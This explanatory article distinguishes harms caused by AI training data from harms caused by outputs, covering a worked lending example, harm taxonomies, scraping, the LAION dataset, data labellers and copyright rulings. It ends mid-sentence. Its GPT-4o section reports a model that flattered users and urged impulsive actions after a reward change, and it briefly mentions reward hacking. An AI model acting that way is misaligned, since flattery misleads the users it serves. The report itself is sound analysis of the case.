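# Harms from AI training data and harms from AI outputs

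## What separates an input harm from an output harm?

An *input harm* from an artificial intelligence (AI) system is one that investigators can trace to what went into training. Developers build most current AI systems from large collections of examples, and gathering those examples can wrong the people whose records, pictures or writing they contain. An *output harm* comes from what the system produces, such as a refusal of credit or a paragraph of text. It can affect people who never appeared in the training data, and it would remain even if the developers had obtained their data lawfully and the data were accurate.

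Input harms and output harms are easy to confuse because much of the damage from bad data shows up only in outputs. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, complained that people blame harms on "biased data" so loosely that the phrase doesn't help anyone find a remedy. Telling the harms apart takes some knowledge of how a learning system works.

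### How developers make and use a learning system

Some computer systems follow rules that a person wrote. Machine learning systems learn from examples instead. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, describes training in *What is AI?* as the process of improving a system's performance through machine learning techniques. This approach suits tasks that people can do but cannot spell out. Anyone can recognise a cat in a photograph, but Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) point out in *Fairness and Machine Learning* that nobody can write down the full set of rules they use to do it.

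A hypothetical lender wants a computer to decide loan applications. It starts with a table of past loans, one row per loan. The columns hold facts about each borrower, such as their postcode and whether their income was steady. Another column holds the *label*, the recorded answer that the system learns to predict, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. This table is the *training data*.

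Somebody had to choose that label. The lender wants to know who is creditworthy, but creditworthiness is a construct that lenders made up for their own purposes, as Barocas and colleagues note, and no column can record it directly. The lender uses repayment as a *proxy*, a variable that stands in for another.

Training also needs an *objective*, the quantity that the process pushes up or down. For the lender it is the average error across past loans. If x is a borrower's row of facts, y the label and f(x) the prediction, a common choice is to minimise

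(1/n) × Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

over all n loans. The computer adjusts the numbers inside f, its *parameters*, until the total stops falling. The result is the *learned model*. For borrowers whose rows look the same, the prediction that makes this sum smallest is the share of them whom the records show as having repaid. If 95 of 100 such borrowers have a 1 in the label column, the best prediction is 95 per cent. The formula has no term for how the lender came by the records or whether they are right, and none for which applicants bear the mistakes.

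Once the model is in use, an applicant's completed form is the *run-time input*, and the predicted chance of repayment is the *output*. The lender then picks a cut-off, say 90 per cent, and refuses everyone below it. Training does not determine this cut-off. The lender's decisions also shape the next round of training, because applicants it refuses never get the chance to leave a record of repayment.

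Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have the same parts on a far larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers and data workers collect, clean and filter an immense number of examples from across the internet. In the first stage of training, the model usually learns to predict the next word, so the word that actually comes next in the text serves as the label. People then write or rate further examples to steer the model's behaviour. A user's prompt is the run-time input and the model's reply is the output.

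The word "input" therefore has two meanings, and official texts use both. The OECD applies it to the data from which developers build a system and also to the prompt or search query that a finished system receives. The European Union's AI Act uses a separate term for each. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "training data" as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and "input data" as the data from which a system produces an output. Below, "input" means training data, both on its own and in the term *input harm*. The loan form and the prompt are called run-time input.

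### Two questions that sort the harms

The first test is whether the harm would have occurred even if the system had never produced an output. If so, it is a *collection harm*, caused by the gathering or use of the training data.

If the harm did need an output, the second question is whether that output would still do harm if the developers had obtained the data lawfully and the data were accurate. If so, the harm is an output harm. If not, because the training data were wrong, skewed or tampered with, it is a *data-flaw harm*, which reaches people through outputs but starts in the data. Collection harms and data-flaw harms are the two kinds of input harm. Published taxonomies make related distinctions. For example, *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) separates "pre-deployment" harms from "direct output" harms.

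For the data to be accurate, the labels must record what they are meant to record, and the examples must cover the kinds of people the lender will use the model on. Accurate data can still reflect an unfair world. Suresh and Guttag give the example of an image search for "CEO". Women led 5 per cent of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so results could match that figure exactly and still reinforce a stereotype. Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women.

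The second question is harder to answer in some cases. A chatbot may reproduce a private letter it was trained on nearly word for word, which researchers call *memorisation*. The letter is accurate, so no flaw in the data explains the harm, but lawful collection might have kept it out of the training data. The output is best seen as spreading a collection harm that began when somebody took the letter.

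### One lender, three kinds of harm

Suppose the lender's table covers 1,000 past loans to each of two groups, A and B. The groups differ in a *protected characteristic*, a trait such as race or sex for which the law forbids certain kinds of discrimination. The lender leaves that trait out of the table. The lender knows which borrowers had steady incomes because it bought their bank-account histories from a budgeting app's maker, which had promised its users never to sell them.

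That purchase is a collection harm. Even if the lender abandoned the project the day before launch, 2,000 people would still have lost control of a detailed record of their spending. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of incident reports for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), would exclude them because it requires a direct link between a system's behaviour and the harm, and a model that has never run has no behaviour.

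The lender goes ahead. The true repayment rate was 95 per cent for borrowers with steady incomes and 80 per cent for those with irregular incomes, in both groups. But 800 of the 1,000 borrowers in group A had steady incomes, compared with 400 in group B. The true *base rate* of repayment, the share of a group that has the outcome, is therefore 92 per cent for A and 86 per cent for B.

The lender's records do not quite match this, because an old ledger from one district, where all the borrowers belong to group B, is missing some cash repayments. Of 200 steady earners there, 190 repaid, but only 150 were recorded as repaying. The model therefore learns a repayment rate of 75 per cent for steady earners with that postcode. When 1,000 new people from each group apply, with the same mix of incomes and addresses as before, the 90 per cent cut-off produces the refusals in the table.

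| New applicants, per 1,000 in each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, with the faulty ledger | 200 | 800 |
| Refused although they would have repaid | 160 | 670 |
| Refused, with the ledger corrected | 200 | 600 |
| Refused although they would have repaid | 160 | 480 |

The data-flaw harm is the difference between the two halves of the table. Correcting the ledger raises the prediction for steady earners in the district from 75 to 95 per cent, and 200 more people in group B get loans, 190 of whom will repay. Leaving out the protected characteristic did not protect these 200 people, because postcode served as a proxy for it. Barocas and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring, where the age at which someone began to program correlates with gender but is also relevant to assessing the applicant.

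The harm that remains in the lower half is output harm. Even if every borrower had agreed to share an account history and every ledger entry were right, the lender would still refuse 600 applicants in group B and 200 in group A. Among people who would have repaid, it would turn away 56 per cent in group B and 17 per cent in group A. The predictions are correct on average, since 80 per cent of irregular earners in each group do repay. Barocas and colleagues explain that when groups have different base rates, a model that faithfully captures the patterns in its data can be expected to have unequal error rates. Answering the two questions locates a harm but doesn't settle whether anyone should be held responsible for it. Whether the lender has done anything unlawful or unjust is contested.

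To classify a bad outcome as an input harm, an investigator must show that an error in the training data changed the result. Some irregular earners in the district also had cash repayments missing from the ledger. Correcting their neighbours' records would raise the prediction for people like them to 80 per cent at most, still below the cut-off, so the lender would refuse them anyway. Their refusals count as output harm even though the records behind them were wrong.

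Real incidents similarly combine several harms. CSET describes a risk-prediction system that the Dutch tax authority used to look for welfare fraud. The system wrongly flagged thousands of families as cheating on childcare benefits, and households lost payments and fell into debt. It also flagged immigrant families disproportionately, because it treated a second nationality as a high-risk factor. Sorting these harms into input and output harms would require information about the records that went into the system, as well as a list of the families it flagged.

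### What the sorting is for

The lender's case shows why it is worth separating the two harms. Buying the account histories wronged past borrowers, while the refusals hurt new applicants, and the two groups need not overlap. Compensating the applicants would do nothing for a past borrower who never wanted another loan.

The harms also require different evidence. To prove the collection harm, a borrower needs the app maker's promise and the contract of sale, but doesn't need to run the model. Comparing the ledger with the branch's cash receipts would reveal the data-flaw harm. To detect the output harm, an investigator would have to examine whom the lender refuses in each group and estimate how many of them would have repaid, which is difficult because refused applicants leave no repayment record. The evidence for the other two harms would not help.

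Attempts to fix a harm go wrong when people misjudge its source. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses smiles on women more often than on men. Her data has too few women, so the detector improves when she collects more pictures of them. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates and gives women lower ratings. He copies her remedy and gathers more records of women, but nothing changes. His labels are human ratings of candidates, which are a poor measure of actual qualification, and more ratings from the same source repeat the fault.

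More loans from the faulty ledger would be just as useless to the lender, and even a perfect ledger would not reduce the output harm. To do that, the lender has to change how it decides. It could look for facts that distinguish reliable irregular earners from unreliable ones, or it could lower its cut-off to 80 per cent and, with the ledger corrected, approve everybody. Approving everybody would end the unequal refusals but raise defaults from 60 on 1,200 loans to 220 on 2,000. The lender would still have to make that choice however clean its data was. Looking for malfunctions would not reveal the problem either, because a system can do harm while working as its makers intended, as Hoffmann repeatedly found in incident reports.

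All of this assumes that somebody can find out what the model does. *Opacity* means that people cannot tell how a system gets from its run-time input to its output, because of secrecy or the model's complexity. An *audit* is a structured examination of a system against a stated standard, by its maker or by others.

Even a system that its owners are free to inspect can go unexamined for a long time. Hoffmann recounts how Arkansas introduced an algorithm to set disabled people's hours of home care under a Medicaid programme. Many recipients lost hours although their health had not changed. They complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the cause until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. It had mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19 per cent of people in the programme.

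## How do published taxonomies draw the line?

Most published classifications draw the line in a different place from where the two questions put it in the lender's case. Where they draw it depends largely on what the classification is for, which differs between a reviewer of academic literature, a regulator and a privacy lawyer.

### Three versions of the line

Mittelstadt and co-authors (2016) grouped ethical concerns about algorithms by the steps an algorithm takes. It turns data into evidence for a conclusion, and the conclusion prompts an action. Three of their six concerns are about the evidence, which can be inconclusive because learning algorithms find correlations and not causes, inscrutable when nobody can see how the algorithm reached its conclusion, or misguided when the data are poor. Two are about the action, which can have unfair outcomes or transformative effects, meaning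 that it changes how people understand and organise their world. The sixth is traceability, the difficulty of finding out what caused a harm and who is responsible for it.

The line between misguided evidence and unfair outcomes is close to the one between data-flaw harm and output harm. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI*, which uses the same headings, explains misguided evidence with the saying "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that a conclusion can be no more reliable or neutral than the data behind it. People can object to an action as an unfair outcome no matter how good the evidence for it was. The map has no obvious place for a collection harm, since it begins once somebody has the data.

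Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues updated the taxonomy in *The Ethics of Algorithms* (2021). Their search found 4,891 papers published between November 2016 and March 2020, and they used the six concerns to organise what they read. They kept all six, calling the three about evidence "epistemic" and the two about actions "normative", with traceability belonging to both groups. They also rejected the idea that enough data will make inconclusive evidence conclusive. For example, a model that predicts patients' outcomes from their vital signs leaves out their will to live, even if every reading is correct.

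Rebecca Slaughter, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (the US agency for consumer protection and competition), had the more practical aim of matching harms with the agency's enforcement powers. *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (Slaughter, Kopec and Batal, 2021) therefore begins with three design flaws. "Faulty inputs" are skewed or unrepresentative data. "Faulty conclusions" are worthless inferences, such as those made by software that claims to read more than sixty personality traits from a 30-second video. The third flaw is a failure to test the system adequately, before or after release.

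The other half of their list covers harms that even sophisticated algorithms can cause. One is proxy discrimination, as when postcode stood in for group membership at the lender. Another is "surveillance capitalism", a business model of gathering personal data to capture and sell attention. Algorithms can also help companies weaken competition.

Slaughter and her colleagues use "inputs" to cover more than training data. One of their examples is the formula that the International Baccalaureate used to estimate scores after it cancelled its 2020 exams. The formula used the past results of each candidate's school, which probably lowered the scores of strong students at weaker schools. Those results may have been accurate, in which case the low scores would be an output harm under the two questions, although Slaughter and her colleagues list them under faulty inputs.

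Solove, in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, a 2025 law review article, divides privacy problems explicitly into inputs and outputs. The input problems concern collection, whether a company scrapes data from the web or obtains it with people's nominal consent. The output problems fall under three headings:

- **Data generation** covers inferences about people, along with false statements and fake images.
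- **Decision-making** covers predictions about people and automated judgements of them.
- **Data analysis** covers surveillance and identification.

Solove aims to show lawmakers what privacy law misses. Many US privacy laws focus on the data companies collect, so a company barred from collecting a fact can sometimes infer it instead. Solove accepts that this blurs the line between training data harms and output harms, because the inferred fact is an output, but inferring it works like collecting new data.

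### Two readings of Amazon's recruiting tool

Solove and Slaughter et al. classify biased training data differently, though they use the same example. Amazon developed a recruiting algorithm that favoured men and abandoned it before deployment. Slaughter et al. treat this as a faulty input, while Solove discusses it under decision-making, which is an output problem.

Both placements suit their purposes. Solove's input problems are intrusions on people's privacy, and an unbalanced set of résumés does not in itself intrude on anyone. The bias becomes a privacy problem when it affects a decision about a person. Slaughter is looking for the point where the developer went wrong, which came before that decision. The category of data-flaw harm accommodates both views.

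The two accounts also differ on what caused the bias, which probably matters more to anyone trying to repair such a tool. Slaughter and her colleagues blame résumés from a mostly male pool of applicants, while Solove blames a decade of hiring data skewed by earlier prejudice. More records of women might fix the first problem but not the second, as with the smile detector and the hiring model.

### Finer schemes

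Several researchers no longer draw a single line. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021), a later version of their framework, identifies seven sources, arranged by the stages of building and using a system. Suresh and Guttag want developers to say exactly which problem they are trying to solve. The last column of the table applies the two questions to each source.

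| Source | What goes wrong | Example | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but the world they describe leads to a harmful model | Word associations learned from ordinary text link "nurse" with women | Output |
| Representation bias | The sample has too few examples of some people or places | About 45 per cent of pictures in ImageNet, a large image dataset, came from the United States and 1 per cent from China | Data-flaw |
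| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor proxy, or a worse one for some groups | Arrests stand in for crimes, although police watch minority communities more closely | Data-flaw |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same facts mean different things | A general language tool mistakes a local rapper's lyrics for aggression | Output |
| Learning bias | Choices made in training, including the objective, widen gaps in performance | Training methods that protect privacy reduce the influence of under-represented examples | Output |
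| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people the system will serve | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4 and 4.4 per cent of two common face benchmarks | Output |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for something it was not meant to do | Courts use a score for the risk of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence | Output |

Of the seven biases, only representation and measurement bias are plainly flaws in training data. Evaluation bias is harder to classify because the flaws are in test data. The model learns nothing from these data, but they cause harm by letting a bad model pass. None of the seven is a collection harm, since Suresh and Guttag set out to explain only the harms that follow from a system's use.

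Suresh and Guttag also write the process as a chain of functions. The function s draws a sample from the population. The functions r and t turn what developers care about into measurable features and labels. Training produces the model f, k scores it, and h combines its prediction with other information to reach a decision. In these terms, the engineer with the hiring model changed s when the problem was in t. But a remedy can sometimes work at a different step from the cause. Historical bias comes from the world, but developers may be able to counter it by changing the data, deliberately over-sampling or under-sampling some groups.

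Chen and colleagues sort the harms of large language models (LLMs) into five stages: pre-deployment, direct outputs, malicious misuse, effects on society as a whole, and particular applications such as medicine. They reviewed 200 studies, hoping to guide safeguards and audits. Besides data collection, their pre-deployment stage includes the carbon emissions of training and the distress of workers who label graphic text.

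Sorting harms by stage can put one problem in two groups. Chen and colleagues list the perpetuation of historical biases under training data and stereotyping under direct output, though stereotyping is often an expression of those biases. *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for assigning responsibility for LLM applications, uses the same five groups but treats them as interdependent, on the grounds that harms accumulate over a system's life.

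In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,612 risks from 65 taxonomies to create a common reference for people who were using conflicting lists. One of the two ways they sort the risks is by cause: whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. They placed 13 per cent of the risks before deployment and 62 per cent after it, while the timing of the rest was unclear.

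Those last figures describe timing rather than source, so they are not shares of input and output harm. A skewed dataset, for example, exists before launch and hurts people afterwards. The percentages also count entries in other people's lists, so they don't measure how often each kind of harm occurs.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, thought the MIT categories of cause were too coarse. To show where prevention was most urgent, they coded 499 reported incidents by harm, by who was harmed and by what had failed. They identified 41 harms and 14 "failure modes". Failures in use appeared in 301 incidents, in development and evaluation in 118, in design in 112 and at release in 9, with some incidents counted more than once. Problematic data collection and use accounted for 86 incidents and poor-quality training data for 25.

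These counts probably understate data problems. Li and colleagues warn that the press may over-report deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of people), while companies have little incentive to publicise problems they find during development. Outsiders can also recognise a deepfake far more easily than a bad label in a private dataset.

### Where the objective belongs

The objective doesn't fit neatly into any of these schemes. It resembles an input because developers choose it before the system produces anything, but it is not data. Suresh and Guttag put it under learning bias, as a modelling choice that developers must correct by changing the objective or the training process. One form of the problem is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on an objective without doing what the developers wanted. Slattery and colleagues put this under AI systems that pursue goals in conflict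 with human ones. None of the 14 failure modes in the incident study is a badly chosen objective, perhaps because public reports seldom reveal what a company trained its system to maximise.

Slaughter and her colleagues use job advertising to illustrate harm that comes from a system's objective. In an experiment they describe, researchers requested the same Facebook audience for several job advertisements. The delivery system, which was designed to win clicks, showed a lumber job to an audience that was 90 per cent male and a supermarket cashier's job to one that was 85 per cent female. Slaughter and her colleagues class this as proxy discrimination, separate from their category of faulty inputs. Past clicks may have accurately recorded who responds to which advertisement, but the choice to maximise clicks still produced the skew.

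User feedback is even harder to classify. A thumbs-up is a reaction to an output, but it becomes a label once a developer trains on it. Prompts can also become training data. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) presents a taxonomy built from Reddit posts. It includes complaints about products that use people's data for training without proper consent, a harm the paper reports not finding in the MIT taxonomy.

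OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, is a test case for these categories. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it starts such updates by fine-tuning a pre-trained base model on ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the model to give replies that score higher on a set of reward signals, which together form the objective. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's admission that the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal.

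An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose ChatGPT could give two replies to someone with a poor business plan. The candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user votes, and the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If votes have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

candid reply: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering reply: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

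Training will favour the flattering reply once w exceeds 0.375, even if every vote accurately records what a user liked.

Whether this is an output harm depends on what the votes were meant to record. If OpenAI wanted to know whether people liked a reply, the data were accurate and the flattery is an output harm. If it wanted to know whether the reply did them good, a thumbs-up is a poor proxy, and the flattery is a data-flaw harm caused by measurement bias. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, fits either reading. OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise how it collected and used feedback.

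The flattery seems better classified as an output harm. In the example, lowering w removes the problem without changing any votes, and OpenAI still considered the votes often useful as a signal. But this classification omits the cause, so someone who knew only that the flattery was an output harm might try to filter ChatGPT's replies and leave the reward signal unchanged.

The real update was more complicated than the example because OpenAI had also changed how it used memory and fresher data. *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*, a news report, quotes OpenAI's view that these changes could have contributed to the sycophancy. Fresher data can enter through training, while memory adds details from earlier chats to the finished model's input at run time.

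Testing also failed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that some testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because users had rated it well in comparison trials. Those trials relied on users' approval, much as the new reward signal did, so they were unlikely to expose a model that had learned to produce answers that users approve of. Slaughter could reasonably call this a failure to test.

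### Whether two classes are enough

One argument for a two-way split is that a harm is more likely to fit several categories in a finer scheme. Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that their seven sources of harm overlap. Slaughter and her colleagues discuss one health-care algorithm, which used patients' past costs to estimate their needs, under both failure to test and proxy discrimination. A simple split can also reveal a gap that a long list might hide, as Solove's does with inferred data, and it helps people choose a remedy, as the lender's case showed.

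The main objection is that the output class is far too broad. It includes deepfake fraud, invented legal citations and the lender's refusals, and a measure that prevents one of these will rarely prevent the others. In the incident study, 198 of the 499 cases involved malicious use, where the system may have done exactly what its user wanted. Other incidents had more than one necessary cause. When people submitted AI-generated falsehoods to a court, Li and colleagues recorded both hallucination, meaning a false statement that a model presents as fact, and improper use, because the user had not checked the output.

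Some harms barely fit either class. The complaints in *Move Fast and Mend Things* include grief at the discontinuation of an AI companion. People grieve because the companion's outputs have stopped, not because of any particular output, and its training data need not be flawed.

Narayanan (2025) argues more broadly in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that people must judge decision-making systems within the organisations and political settings that use them, because an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous" relationship with what happens to people. When the lender refuses an applicant, the effect on her depends on whether she can appeal and whether another lender will take her, and neither fact appears in the training data or the model's prediction.

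These objections are good reasons to use more than two classes, but separating training-data harms from output harms is still useful. It settles whether correcting the data, or obtaining them lawfully, would have prevented the harm. If not, an investigator still has to look for the cause among the objective, the cut-off, the testing and the way people used the system. For the GPT-4o update, the investigator would record an output harm and name the added reward signal as its likely main cause.

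## What harm is done by taking and using training data?

The lender wronged its borrowers when it bought their account histories, before it had a model to run. Developers of much larger systems have done similar things to people whose photographs they copied and to authors whose books they downloaded. They have also paid workers to read and label disturbing material so that a model could learn from the labels. These are all collection harms, because they would have happened even if the developers had never released a system.

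### Personal data copied from the web

Developers get much of the personal data they use by *scraping*, the automated copying of large amounts of material from websites. Xiao recounts in *Bad Bots* how Clearview AI secretly scraped more than three billion images from sites such as Facebook and Twitter to build a facial recognition program. Clearview defended this by arguing that users had no privacy interest in the images because they had made them public.

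Solove calls this way of thinking the "secrecy paradigm", because it treats a fact as private only if someone conceals it. But people usually share facts about themselves with family, colleagues or a group of people with the same illness, and expect the information to stay roughly there. Scraping removes what lawyers call practical obscurity, the partial protection that technically public facts have because they are scattered and hard to find.

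Solove supports this with two decisions of the US Supreme Court. In 1989 the Court refused to release FBI dossiers on individuals, although the facts in them came from public records, because a single computerised summary differs greatly from papers spread across the country's courthouses. In 2018 it found a privacy interest in records of a person's location, even though much of the movement was in public. The first case concerned government files, and the second concerned whether police needed a warrant to get phone companies' records, so neither establishes that a private company breaks the law when it scrapes. But they undermine Clearview's claim that nobody can have a privacy interest in public information.

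Legislators also disagree about whether privacy law should protect publicly available information. California's consumer privacy law exempts most of it, while Colorado's exempts only government records and what people have themselves made public. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such exemption in most circumstances. Asking for consent doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because companies can obtain it in name only. In 2023 the video-call company Zoom changed its privacy notice so that users "consented" to the use of their data for any purpose, including AI training, but it backed down when the public noticed.

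Defenders of open collection have a better argument than Clearview's, which is that a rule requiring consent from everyone named on a page would stop search engines as well as Clearview. Hartzog and Solove grant in *The Great Scrape* that web search, archives and scientific research all depend on scraping. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a case about computer-access law, a US appeals court also warned that letting platforms decide who collects public profiles may create "information monopolies". A social network could still train on its own users' posts, but a newcomer would have none to train on.

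This is a strong argument against banning scraping, but it does little to justify any particular scrape. An archive and a face-search service can copy the same photograph and expose the person in it to very different risks. Solove would let governments put conditions on how others use the public records they release, and platforms already do something similar in their terms of service. Someone would still have to decide which uses to allow, and doing that for billions of pages would be expensive.

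### Abuse images and the people who label them

LAION-5B shows what can enter a dataset that nobody has looked through. LAION, a German non-profit, published it in 2022 as a list of about 5.85 billion links to web images, with captions. Developers trained early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that a LAION training dataset contained 3,226 entries suspected of linking to images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. Thiel relied largely on digital fingerprints of images that child-protection organisations already knew about, which let him search without viewing the material. His count is probably too low, because fingerprints cannot match an image that nobody has reported.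 LAION withdrew the dataset and released a new version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed.

Every copy of such an image wrongs the child again, whether or not anyone trains a model on it. Anyone who had downloaded the linked pictures possessed illegal images, probably without knowing. Releasing a cleaned list did not remove those copies or change the models that developers had already trained. Only about one in 1.8 million entries was suspected, too few to affect how well most models performed, so a developer checking only for accuracy would have had no reason to look for them.

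Keeping abusive material out of a model's replies usually requires people to read or view examples of it. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023 that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, employed by the contractor Sama, to label passages describing child abuse, murder, torture and self-harm. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter for ChatGPT. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. They told Perrigo they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70.

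All four workers whom Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. Four interviews are too few to show how common such injuries are, but they are enough to show that the harm occurs. Developers also cause this harm while trying to prevent another, since Sama's workers read large amounts of abusive text to reduce how much of it ChatGPT's users see.

### What the courts have decided about copyright

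Authors, musicians and photographers have sued AI companies for acquiring copies of their work, training on the copies, storing the work inside a model and reproducing it in outputs. Courts have often ruled differently on these acts within a single case.

| Case | Acquiring copies | Training | The model itself | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (US, 2025) | Pirated library not fair use; settled | Fair use for purchased books | No ruling | Not part of the claim |
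| *Kadrey v. Meta* (US, 2025) | Downloads judged together with training; file-sharing claim left open | Fair use, on the evidence offered | No ruling | No substantial copying shown |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Germany, 2025) | Preparing the data permitted | Not exempt where the model memorised the lyrics | Infringement | Infringement |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (UK, 2025) | Database claim withdrawn | Claim withdrawn | No infringement; Getty appealed | Copyright claim withdrawn; limited trade mark infringement |
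| *GEMA v. Suno* (Germany, 2026) | Unlawful access | Infringement | Infringement | Infringement |

US courts decide these cases mainly under *fair use*, a doctrine that allows some copying without the copyright holder's permission. Judges weigh several factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

In *Bartz*, authors sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for downloading millions of books from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup held that AI companies may train on books they have bought legally, as JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports, but he did not excuse the pirated library. The remaining claim was about how Anthropic had obtained the books rather than its training on them, and the parties settled it for $1.5 billion.

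The Anthropic class action settlement covers 482,460 books. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) estimates the payment at about $3,000 a book, four times the legal minimum for ordinary infringement. That sum is not based on lost sales, so it is a poor measure of the harm to authors. Authors who had not registered their books with the US Copyright Office in time get nothing, although Anthropic may have copied their work in the same way. Several appeals followed the approval in July 2026, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

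Two days after Alsup's ruling in June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer on training, but for different reasons. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated books. Chhabria thought the most important question was whether a model trained on novels would flood the market with competing novels, even if none of them copied a sentence. Alsup had compared that complaint to objecting when schools teach children to write well. Chhabria rejected the comparison because no child can produce books on that scale. But the plaintiffs had offered almost no evidence of such a flood, so Meta won. The ruling applied only to those thirteen authors, and others remained free to sue.

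Sales lost to machine-written rivals are an output harm under the two questions, because the losses would continue even if Meta had bought every book. Chhabria was still willing to count them in deciding whether the training was lawful under copyright law.

In September 2026, a US appeals court upheld a finding that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on material owned by Westlaw, a competing service, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Lawyers still expect others to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases.

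EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to extract information such as patterns and trends, but no general fair use doctrine. GEMA, which collects royalties for German musicians, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court accepted the exception for assembling the training text and converting it into machine-readable form. The court refused to extend the exception to lyrics that remained in the trained model, because storing a song is not a step towards analysing it. It also held OpenAI liable for the outputs, because GEMA had used only simple prompts. The judgment was not final.

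The same court went further in July 2026, when it ruled that the music generator Suno could not rely on the exception at all. Suno had extracted recordings from YouTube by bypassing a technical protection, so it had no lawful access to the songs. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the court also rejected the US fair use defence, partly because the model could generate music substantially similar to the originals. Suno can still appeal.

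A British judge reached the opposite conclusion about Stability AI's model Stable Diffusion. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability but dropped its claim about training because it could not connect the training with the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim about outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. Getty still argued that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but Ward Hadaway's *Getty Images v Stability AI High Court judgment* reports that the model "did not store or reproduce" Getty's works. Getty won only on trade marks, because a few early outputs bore versions of its watermarks.

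Getty got permission to appeal on the copyright point, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* gives the hearing date as November 2026. Whatever the Court of Appeal decides, the case has not yet produced a British ruling on whether the training itself was lawful.

The EU's highest court may soon overrule parts of the Munich judgments. In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher complains that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's news articles and reproduced them in Gemini's answers. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the judges in November that training involves reproduction, which the text and data mining exception generally permits. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EuGH-Gutachten* that developers must still have lawful access to the works, which rules out pirate sites. The opinion does not bind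 the court, which is still deliberating.

Szpunar thought the questions about training were hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles. Gemini can also fetch an article from the web while answering a question, and in that case the article is run-time input. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thinks infringement of the publisher's rights depends on whether the chatbot got round a barrier such as a paywall, and on whether the answer repeats the article's wording so recognisably that a reader no longer needs the original. Retelling the facts is allowed. A publisher who loses readers this way suffers no input harm, even though a copied article in a chatbot's reply looks much the same whether it came from training data or the web.

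### How models come to store what they were trained on

The courts in Munich and London disagreed partly about memorisation. A language model can usually predict the next word in its training text from general patterns of language. But if the same passage appears hundreds of times because people quote and repost it, training can make each successive word so probable that the model will reproduce the whole passage.

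*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduced more of their training data when they were larger, when passages occurred more often in the data, and when they were prompted with more of the preceding text.

Researchers who can examine a model's probabilities don't have to wait for it to recite anything. They take a passage from a book and calculate how likely the model is to continue it exactly. Models divide text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. If p₁ is the probability that the model gives the correct first token, p₂ the probability of the correct second token after that, and so on, the probability of an exact 50-token continuation is

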